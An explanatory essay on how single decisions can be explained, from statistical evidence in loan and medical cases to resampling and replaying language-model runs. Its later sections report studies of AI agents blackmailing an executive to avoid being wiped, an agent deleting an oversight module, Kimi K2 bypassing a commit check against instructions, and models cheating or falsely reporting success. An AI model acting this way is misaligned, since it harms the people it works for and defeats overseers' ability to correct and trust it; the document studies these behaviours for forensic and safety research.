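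Most people would feel better about a verdict based on an eyewitness, even one who is sometimes mistaken. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, trace the difference to sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb the fence, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. (With Cohen's exact numbers, one more payer would produce a tie, so it is easier to imagine that only 400 people paid.)

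Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, because that could mean accepting more wrong verdicts. They argue instead that if courts held spectators liable on the basis of attendance figures, a spectator would have no incentive to pay, since he would lose the case either way.

This account fits lending less well because the bank is making a prediction. Whether somebody paid at the gate can affect what an eyewitness reports, but a future repayment can't affect what is already in Ana's file. At best, her record may reflect something lasting about her, such as how carefully she manages money, that will also affect whether she repays. If the bank could use only evidence that is sensitive in the way an eyewitness report is, it could hardly lend to anyone.

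Philosophers who write about discrimination have proposed standards that a bank could more easily meet. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), in *We Are All Different*, suggests that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By this standard, the bank treats Ana badly if it could easily have asked how long she has lived at her address but didn't. Benjamin Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, focuses more on autonomy. He argues that we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and that we shouldn't treat her future choices as though other people's behaviour had already settled them. If Ana has paid her mortgage on time for ten years, the bank should give that some weight, even if most borrowers in her row default.

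Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, turn similar ideas into a duty for decision-makers. They argue that a lender or judge should not presume that a rule suits a particular person merely because it is accurate on average. Before making a decision that harms her, the decision-maker must take care to exclude the possibility that she is an exception, and more serious harms require more care. Cen and Raghavan compare this duty with a 1976 US Supreme Court decision that rejected mandatory death sentences and required sentencers to consider each offender's character, record and circumstances.

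Cen and Raghavan think that rules learned from data need special attention, even though human rules have exceptions too. A job applicant whom one recruiter underrates may impress the next, but if many employers use the same program, it can underrate the applicant every time. People can be exceptions even when their group is common in the training data. The model may be too simple to represent them, conditions may have changed since it was trained, or the form may leave out a relevant fact, such as how long Ana has lived at her address.

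Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to weigh individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation means using more of the relevant facts about a person, although a more detailed description matches fewer earlier cases. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. They imagine a state that decides whether to lock up a newborn for life by predicting whether the child will commit murder. Even a prediction that used everything anyone could know at birth would not justify locking up the child.

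Someone can invoke this right without proving that the decision was mistaken. Ana can never show that she would have repaid, just as a defendant denied bail can never show that they would have come to court. But she can still argue that the bank did not have good enough grounds to refuse her. Of every 100 people in her row, 40 would repay a loan. Refusing all 100 may be acceptable for a small loan they could get elsewhere, but much less so if they would lose their homes without it.

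### Does an explanation make the evidence individual?

Suppose the bank's letter tells Ana that her mortgage counted 0.1 against her. This sounds more like evidence about Ana than "40% of such borrowers repay". But the bank calculated the 0.1 from its model, her record and a comparison group, and everyone in her row gets the same letter. Of the people who receive it, 40% would repay:

P(repay | record, explanation) = P(repay | record)

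The equation holds for any explanation that a program computes from the same inputs, however detailed it is. If the program draws random samples, the letters may differ slightly, but those differences carry no information about the borrowers. The rodeo organiser could also explain the lawsuit to a spectator by saying, "I'm suing you because you were in the stands, and most people in the stands hadn't paid," but this would add no evidence that the spectator hadn't paid.

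The explanation may still lead to better evidence. Suppose Ana reads that the bank would have approved her if she did not have a second job, and she replies that she left that job in spring. The bank calls her former employer, who confirms it. The employer's answer is sensitive in Enoch and colleagues' sense, because it would have been different if she still worked there. The bank now knows something about Ana that it does not know about the other people in her row.

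An explanation can also show what kind of facts a decision rests on. If the main reason is Ben's late payments, the lender is responding to something he did, and he has an incentive to pay on time in future. But if it is his postcode, he has good grounds to complain that the lender is judging him by his neighbours. This difference matters on Eidelson's account, and without an explanation Ben may be unable to tell which kind of reason the lender used.

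An explanation can therefore contribute to individual treatment only if the bank is prepared to consider the applicant's reply. A bank that sends out attributions and ignores the replies is still relying on the same statistic. Banks can also treat applicants as individuals without calculating attributions, by showing them their data, inviting corrections and reconsidering their cases.

### What people need in order to use their rights

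Under the GDPR, the explanation is supposed to help people contest a decision, but they may contest it for different reasons, which require different information.

| What the person wants to do | What she needs | How a local explanation helps |
|---|---|---|
| correct wrong data | the entries the bank used | it may show which errors matter, but an attribution can mislead |
| find out what would have changed the decision | the model's output for a changed record | a counterfactual explanation gives her this |
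| judge whether the decision was justified | the evidence for the rule, its error rate and what it leaves out | very little |

The Court of Justice noted that the right to check one's data comes from the general right of access to them, not from the right to an explanation of the decision. If the clerk never recorded that Ana had left her second job, she needs to see that entry. The explanation's attribution of 0 for that job might even discourage her from correcting the entry, although the correction would get her the loan.

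Counterfactual explanations are better suited to the second purpose. "We would have approved you without a second job" is a fact about the model that the bank can check by running the model once. However, there may be many such facts about one decision. Ana has two counterfactual explanations, but Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. A bank that has to give only one can choose one that doesn't embarrass it.

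*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accepts that the structural problems of counterfactual explanations have no simple technical solution. It recommends giving people several such explanations, along with background knowledge that helps them judge what they have been told. Critics of the right to explanation conclude instead that the information people would need to contest decisions is too costly to provide. A full justification may be expensive, but running a loan model on a few more altered records costs almost nothing. The bank could also let applicants choose some of the changes, so that someone who suspected discrimination could ask about her sex or postcode.

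Neither method shows whether the bank was justified in refusing Ana. To judge that, she would want to know how many earlier borrowers the 40% is based on, how recent their loans were, and whether anyone had checked facts such as time at the same address. She might also argue that a 40% chance of repaying should be enough. A local explanation takes the model as given, so it cannot resolve a complaint about the model itself.

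*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects more broadly that somebody who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation made by a different system, not the model. Ana would indeed gain nothing by persuading the bank that her mortgage should have an attribution of −0.05. But the paper goes too far in claiming that such explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. SHAP calculates its values from the model's scores, and a counterfactual explanation can be exactly right about what the model would do.

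### When the bank writes the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the explanation to be informative, from adversarial ones. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model have no reason to deceive themselves. But a bank that expects an applicant to use its explanation in a lawsuit has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest, and it usually has many explanations to choose from.

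The bank can choose the explanation method and its settings, the comparison group, and even the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both made the same prediction for a patient. For a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. They also trained two classifiers on breast cancer data, one properly, to 96% accuracy, and the other on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can look sensible even if the model has learned nothing.

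The bank can take advantage of this without lying, since it can use a standard method and report the result accurately while still picking the version it likes best. CK's case suggests that the problem may be worse in practice, because the Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she received was factually wrong.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable in adversarial situations. An examiner can check whether an explanation is related to the decision only if she can run the model on records she chooses. But with that access, she can test the model for discrimination directly and doesn't need the bank's explanation. They add that if society is unwilling to give companies this much discretion, it will have to forbid black-box models and require models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

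This argument is convincing for regulators, but Ana cannot run the model herself. A counterfactual explanation gives her the result of one run. The bank may have selected it in its own interest, but a court or regulator can check whether it is true by running the model once. Attributions are harder to enforce, because the bank can defend very different numbers as correct. Explanations can also save work for an examiner who trusts the bank, as in Yadav and colleagues' audits.

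The Court's rule on trade secrets could help combine the two approaches. Ana would get a short explanation, and a court or regulator could demand the protected details to check the explanation. Success will depend on whether regulators have the staff and expertise to carry out such checks.

### Doctors and single patients

Medicine is a fairer test of local explanations, because the people who build a diagnostic system and the doctors who use it mostly want the same thing. The doctors are also experts, so they might be able to tell from an explanation whether to trust the system about a particular patient.

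Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors should not expect an explanation of a single prediction to show whether they can trust it. One common kind of explanation, a heat map, marks the parts of an X-ray that most affected the prediction. If it highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to some irrelevant feature of the image, and doctors tend to assume that the model used what they would have looked for. The explanation is also an approximation that may be wrong for this patient. Ghassemi and colleagues thought such methods could help developers examine a model's general behaviour, but they considered thorough testing on many patients a better reason to trust the model than an explanation of a single case.

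Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help doctors notice a bad model, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

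| Clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| standard model | +2.9 points |
| standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| biased model | −11.3 points |
| biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have exposed the biased model, but doctors regained only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with it. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have made no difference. The experiment used written cases and one kind of explanation, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better with real patients or clearer explanations.

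A later experiment suggests that local explanations can make doctors more inclined to agree with an AI. For *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the relevant region of the image highlighted, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, the physicians who saw highlighted regions were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the others, so highlighting did not help them reject bad advice.

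Researchers have since tried explanations that resemble a specialist's reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. The system named the features that dermatologists look for and showed where it had found them. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with these explanations than with the same kind of AI support alone.

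This result is more encouraging than the one for heat maps, but explanations that help on average may not help a particular doctor. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's predictions and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. A hospital that wants to rely on explanations would therefore have to test them with its own staff, including on cases where the model is wrong.

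## When the decision is one random sample from a language model

The bank's loan model always gives Ana a score of 0.4, but a language model assessing her application might refuse her in one run and approve her in the next. An AI agent could blackmail somebody once and then behave well every time its developers repeat the task. In such cases, it is unclear what an explanation of the single decision should explain.

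### How one prompt leads to many decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a raw score zᵢ and converts the raw scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 87%, and at 0 the model always picks it.

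A part of the program called the sampler then chooses the next token. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. At a temperature of 1, the second token's stretch runs from 0.64 to 0.84, so a draw of 0.70 selects it. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the process, so one different draw can change everything that follows. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a few different tokens lead a customer-support agent to pass a refund dispute to a human instead of looking up the order. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, have many more points at which two runs can diverge.

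The probability of a complete text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of a decision is the sum of these products over all texts that lead to it. Nobody can calculate that sum directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens. Anyone with access to the model can estimate it by running the model, say, 100 times and counting the decisions. This is called resampling, and it can start from the prompt or from any point in a text the model has already written.

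### Does the single run have a propensity?

Nobody can repeat Ana's loan, but we can run a language model many times with exactly the same prompt and settings. If 86% of a very large number of runs end in blackmail, the 86% seems to measure what Popper called a propensity, a tendency the set-up would have even if it were run only once.

The figure still depends on where the rerun starts. Suppose an agent blackmails in 86% of runs from the prompt. In one run, it notes that an executive is having an affair, and 95% of continuations from that point end in blackmail. It then expresses a doubt, which lowers the figure to 60%, and drafts a threatening subject line, which raises it to 99%. All four figures are correct for the same run. Under Reichenbach's rule, we would use the latest starting point because it gives the most detailed description. But after the last token, the figure is 100% and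 doesn't explain why the agent chose blackmail.

Another difficulty is that computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore describe a model's output as a draw from a distribution before the seed is fixed, and as certain once the seed and all the other conditions are fixed. The run had an 86% propensity to end in blackmail given the prompt, and 100% given the prompt and the seed. Railton, who wanted explanations to cite real chances, would presumably reject the 86%.

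In practice this matters little, since the only way to find out whether a given seed leads to blackmail is to run the model. The 86% is a measurable property of the model, prompt and settings when the seed is not specified. It is therefore a better candidate for a single-case probability than Ana's 40%, though it still depends on how the case is described.

### Rerunning a blackmail decision

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models in simulated scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. In a version of that scenario, a company's AI assistant learns from its emails that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only an executive called Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The models' written reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which can seem to explain the blackmail.

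Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether these sentences make a difference. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence, they cut the text off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Another model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the outcomes when the sentence was present (Q) with the outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place (P):

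importance = Σ P(a) log [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

The sum runs over the six categories a, and it is zero if replacing the sentence makes no difference.

By this measure, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. But when experimenters delete an idea, the model often writes it again. If they delete a plan to threaten Kyle and the model writes the same plan two sentences later, the outcome stays the same even if the plan is essential. The repeated plan is like the second assassin, who would have fired if the first had not.

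Macar and colleagues therefore measured each sentence's resilience. They resampled from the sentence's position and found the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there, counting the rounds until the idea stopped coming back. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that set out a plan. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 53%.

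The result for plans is less informative than it looks. If no version of "threaten to expose the affair" appears in a continuation, the model has probably not blackmailed anyone, so Macar and colleagues partly selected the outcome when they selected such continuations. The result for self-preservation is more interesting, because a model could easily threaten Kyle without mentioning its own survival.

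Even so, the result concerns only the sentences, not everything that might lead a model to protect itself. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves in place the emails about the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's goals. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and warn that a model's internal processes may not match its text. The finding also describes a type of sentence, and one particular sentence in one run could have mattered more. With 100 continuations, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so an effect of 3 points can be detected only by averaging over many sentences.

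The experimenters also added sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other runs or other models changed the blackmail rate little, and about a quarter of them had no visible effect even on the next few lines. When the experimenters resampled until the model produced a sentence with the desired meaning, only 11% of the resulting sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines, and some of the resampled sentences eliminated blackmail. An inserted sentence that the model would not have written there resembles the impossible records that SHAP can feed to a loan model, so the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how the model behaves on its own text.

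### Influences that no sentence mentions

A model's reasoning sometimes leaves out what influenced its decision. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions where the hint raised the share of runs giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

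They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and this rate usually rose gradually from sentence to sentence. Models given the hint also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less frequently.

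An investigator who looked for a single sentence where the hint took effect would therefore usually not find one. But the 40 questions were chosen because the hint worked on them, and Macar and colleagues note that such hints do not change the answer more than 80% of the time.

In a third experiment, a model decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a Black or white man or woman. For each of eight résumés and each kind of name, the experimenters generated 500 decisions and then resampled once from every sentence of the reasoning. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, strongly lowered the chance of an interview.

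Sentences that raised this chance were slightly more common for Black women than for white men, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of race and gender, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. These findings help explain why the two groups had different interview rates, but they don't show that a particular white man would have got an interview under another name, because the same candidate could get a yes in one run and a no in the next.

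### Was the instruction necessary in this run?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating AI incidents, reports a test by Hopman and colleagues that changed the prompt instead of the reasoning. When they removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals", Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which somebody reported a similar test of the original study and its lead author, Aengus Lynch, replied that the behaviour persists without the line. A rate of 18% is consistent with both observations.

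The instruction clearly made blackmail more common. The probability of necessity is the chance that a run that had the instruction and ended in blackmail would have ended differently without the instruction. The blackmail rates with and without the instruction do not determine this probability on their own.

- If each run has a fixed threshold that applies with and without the instruction, the 18% of runs that blackmail without it are all among the 86% that blackmail with it. The instruction was necessary in (86 − 18) / 86 = 79% of the runs that ended in blackmail.
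- If the two outcomes are independent, 18% of the runs that blackmailed would have done so anyway, so the instruction was necessary in 82% of them.
- At the other extreme, the runs that blackmail without the instruction are, as far as possible, those that behave well with it. Only 14 runs in 100 behave well with it, so at least 4 of the 18 must be among the 86. The instruction was then necessary in 82 / 86 = 95%.

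All three arrangements produce blackmail rates of exactly 86% and 18%. As in the drug trials, collecting more outputs would not show which arrangement is right, because each output comes from a run either with the instruction or without it.

### Replaying the same luck

It seems possible to close this gap on a computer by removing only the instruction and repeating the run with the same random numbers. The answer then depends on how the sampler uses those numbers.

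An invented agent chooses its action with a single random draw between 0 and 1. With the instruction, it blackmails 86% of the time and accepts the shutdown 14% of the time. Without the instruction, it makes a professional appeal 82% of the time and blackmails 18% of the time. If the sampler lists blackmail first, draws below 0.86 lead to blackmail with the instruction, and draws below 0.18 lead to it without. If the sampler lists appeals first and blackmail second, draws below 0.86 still lead to blackmail with the instruction, because appeals have zero probability in that case, but without the instruction, draws from 0.82 to 1 lead to it. Only draws between 0.82 and 0.86 then lead to blackmail both with and without the instruction.

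| How the sampler chooses | Instruction was necessary in |
|---|---|
| one draw, blackmail listed first | 79% of blackmail runs |
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 80% |
| fresh random numbers | 82% |
| one draw, appeals listed first | 95% |

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a similar example to show that the order of a list can change what would have happened without changing any probability. They wanted to find out which patients a different treatment policy might have saved, and proposed a sampler that does not depend on the order. It draws a separate random number gᵢ for every option, from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and chooses the option with the largest total:

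choice = the option i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To find a counterfactual outcome, one keeps every gᵢ and changes only the probabilities. In the three-action example, 86% of draws lead to blackmail with the instruction, and 17.5% lead to blackmail both with and without it. The instruction was therefore necessary in 1 − 17.5 / 86 = 80% of the blackmail runs.

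Gumbel-max models have a property called counterfactual stability, which means the outcome can switch only to an option whose probability has grown relative to that of the original choice. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two tokens, A and B, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the sampler chose A, and a change to the prompt raises A to 70%, the sampler must still choose A. With only two options, counterfactual stability amounts to the fixed threshold and gives 79%.

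Stability is a reasonable requirement, but Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could show that it holds. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, defend the Gumbel-max model mainly because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choices. Chatzi and colleagues cite work arguing that stability suits some applications better than others. They also tried the simple sampler with one draw per token, and its replayed texts differed more from the originals.

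Replays by Chatzi and colleagues show that a small edit can greatly change a long text. A model wrote a story in which Captain Lyra finds a magical island, reaches for its treasure and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and replayed the story with the same noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story ended with Maeve kissing her lost love. Once two texts diverge, the same noise is applied to different sentences, so the replayed outcome of a long blackmail run may be almost independent of the original. That would put the instruction's necessity closer to 82% than to 79%.

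If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues can infer random numbers that could have produced the text. Many sets of numbers fit, so the method gives a range of possible alternatives. In one test, they edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. A sentence saying the museum was founded in Paris in 1308 became one saying a pope founded it in Rome in 1108, so the edit had evidently changed more than the location. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing by recording the noise and replaying it after changing the score specified in the prompt.

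### Does fixing the seed settle the matter?

A developer who saved the seed can avoid choosing among theoretical samplers, because the agent had an actual one. Running the same program with the same seed but without the instruction gives a definite answer about this run, just as deleting Ana's second job gives a definite effect on her score. (The seed alone is not enough if the change comes partway through the output. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the random numbers would then start again at the wrong place, so their program stores the generator's state at every token.)

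That answer is true of the program, but it may depend on details that nobody cares about. Reordering the vocabulary could reverse it without changing any of the agent's probabilities. Harmless edits to the prompt could reverse it too. Suppose that deleting the company's address leaves the blackmail rate at 86% but changes the course of each run, as Maeve's name did. If the new outcomes are independent of the old ones, 14% of the runs that ended in blackmail would end differently. In each of those runs, the agent would not have blackmailed Kyle without the address, yet deleting it would not reduce blackmail overall.

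An investigator therefore cannot tell an influential instruction from an irrelevant one with a single replay. Replaying many seeds can separate them, because the irrelevant edit creates about as many new cases of blackmail as it removes, but the investigator is then comparing rates again.

An exact replay is also hard on ordinary servers. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one scores higher. Another customer's request could therefore be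 part of why an agent blackmailed someone, even though the content of that request played no role.

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0, when the model uses no random draws. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, and that all 1,000 were identical after the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using more processors tended to increase the variation, while calculating with more digits largely removed it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that these numerical errors shift the token probabilities, so they may also affect runs at higher temperatures. A prompt's propensity to produce a given decision can therefore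 vary slightly with the load on the server.

Engineers can make a language model's output exactly reproducible. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how LMSYS built deterministic calculation into SGLang, a widely available program for running language models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) considers exact reproducibility a solvable engineering problem, though it slows the system down. Agents are harder to replay because they use websites, databases and other services that change. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that replaying an incident requires at least the full message history and copies of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used live services, investigators might have to simulate the responses with another language model.

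### Do overseers need more than the distribution?

One could reply that the people responsible for an AI system don't need to know what would have happened in each run. A developer deciding whether to keep the instruction needs to know that it raises the blackmail rate from 18% to 86%. Removing it would prevent about 6,800 cases in 10,000 similar runs, whichever runs those turned out to be. Ravfogel and colleagues note that questions about the effects of interventions do not depend on how the sampler works. Macar and colleagues go further and argue that a single piece of reasoning is not enough to understand a reasoning model. Dawid and Senn similarly argue that doctors can choose a treatment without knowing what it would do to each patient.

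This reply is right for choosing prompts and safeguards, but it works less well for assigning responsibility for harm already done. If Kyle sued whoever wrote the instruction, rates of 86% and 18% would satisfy the "but-for" test, because the range starts at 79%. If removing the instruction had reduced the rate only to 50%, the range would be 42% to 58%, and the outcome of the case might depend on a replay with the original seed, whose result can change with the order of the vocabulary.

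Measuring a distribution also takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, its developers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. They can reduce the number of samples they need by starting from the middle of the original run. If one continuation in five from that point leads to the same action, 100 continuations are enough to study what makes the action more or less likely from there. But those continuations share everything the agent had already written, so developers cannot use them to learn how it got to that point or how often other runs would get there.

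## Investigating a single action by an AI agent

Suppose a company asks its coding agent to make a slow service faster. The agent deletes a module that records the agent's commands and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer. The service does get faster. The agent has done this only once, and the company has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or was trying to escape supervision.

The answer affects what the company should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which discusses a similar case, points out that if the agent was confused, it would be enough to add a simple filter, such as one that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them. An agent that deliberately removed the monitoring would find a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

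The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It defines a harmful action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system did harm without realising it. A more basic question is whether the agent caused the event at all. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) credits Schneider and Breitinger with framing this question as a forensic problem. It also cites a study that examines an autonomous agent and treats the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened.

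### From suspicion to experiment

*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, describes a two-step method. Investigators first read the agent's written reasoning for ideas about why it acted. They then change the prompt or the environment, rerun the agent, and check whether its behaviour changes as each idea predicts.

In the invented case, the reasoning might mention that the module delays every request. The agent may have wanted speed, but it may also have mistaken the module for leftover code, or wanted less oversight. These explanations predict different results:

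| Change before the rerun | It wanted speed | It saw leftover code | It wanted less oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the module causes no delay | deletions stop | deletions continue | deletions continue |
| a comment says the module is in use | deletions continue | deletions stop | deletions continue |
| the module monitors a different agent | deletions continue | deletions continue | deletions stop |

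Real experiments are harder to interpret. According to the post, an edit can have side effects. For example, the comment might lead the agent to treat the situation as a possible test. An edit can also leave part of the cause in place, and some factors have a visible effect only after another factor is removed.

Suppose the agent deletes the module in 12% of reruns, but in only 2% of reruns where the module causes no delay. By the same rule as in the drug trials, the delay was necessary for at least (12 − 2) / 12 = 83% of the deletions. The company then knows that the agent usually deletes the module for speed. But up to one in six deletions could have happened without the delay, and the reruns do not show whether the original deletion was one of them.

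The method also requires the company to monitor its agents' work, which the post says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to do internally. The monitoring must raise few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of labour. To repeat the incident, investigators need the saved messages and files. Finally, the agent's reasoning has to be readable. The post argues that investigators need the reasoning to find out which questions to ask, so even a monitor that could correctly answer every yes/no question about the agent would not be enough. According to the post, the method should work on powerful AI systems, but not on superintelligent ones.

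### A shortcut by Kimi K2 Thinking

The post's worked example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers asked it to set up an automatic check on a code library, add a small marker file and commit that file (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or commit its file in a way that violated the instructions. It did the latter in 13% of runs.

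The model's reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. A lazy model should take fewer shortcuts when there is less to fix, and the rate of shortcuts did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. They also considered whether the model had misunderstood the task and believed it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have said that the errors should be left alone when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did.

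The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove of the workaround. They let Kimi choose the scope of a review of its work, where a narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. They expected that if Kimi had something to hide, it would choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work, but it did not.

The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that this could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the test, failed to understand the choice, or been unwilling to cover up something it knew to be wrong.

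Some invented numbers help to show how much the missing cover-up is worth. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Kimi knew it was defying the developer, and that the test had a 40% chance of exposing a model that knew. If a model that did not know would always pass, the result lowers the 20% to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 13%

Running the same test a thousand more times would hardly help, because a model that misunderstands the choice will probably misunderstand it every time.

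The test also measures something narrower than the post's definition of misalignment. A model that ignored an instruction, knowing that the user would be annoyed, and made no attempt to conceal it would pass the review test but still be misaligned by the definition. Kimi's third-person answers suggest that it could tell what the instructions required, at least when asked. It also wrote that its own approach was "more proper than the user's", so it seems to have noticed a difference between the two. The result is better evidence against the more alarming possibility that Kimi routinely conceals the shortcuts it takes.

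### Does a single run have a motive?

According to the post, a single run may not contain enough to identify the motive for some behaviour. Models sometimes seem to aim at looking successful rather than at succeeding, for example by reporting that a program works when it doesn't. This could be misalignment or a lack of ability. The post describes the two as very difficult to tell apart from a single trajectory, the record of one run, and the difference as "maybe undefined" in that case.

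Comparing many runs could separate inability from other explanations of a false report. Suppose that, on equally hard tasks, a model makes false reports in 5% of runs when it expects a reviewer to check its work and in 30% when it doesn't. A lack of ability can't explain that gap. If the rate instead rose only with task difficulty, inability would be the more natural explanation.

The post looks for patterns because it defines motives as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. A motive in this sense belongs to a set of runs, much as a frequency belongs to a group of borrowers. An investigator who ascribes a motive to one run therefore has to decide which set that run belongs to, and the choice can change the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated in the researchers' solo puzzles, and they found it very hard to stop this with prompts, but most of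 the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. Whether an investigator would call the model a cheat depends largely on which of these two sets of runs they looked at.

The post, drawing on the researcher Jack Lindsey, notes that one part of a network might drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. There may then be no single answer to what the model "really" wanted, not even one that nobody can discover.

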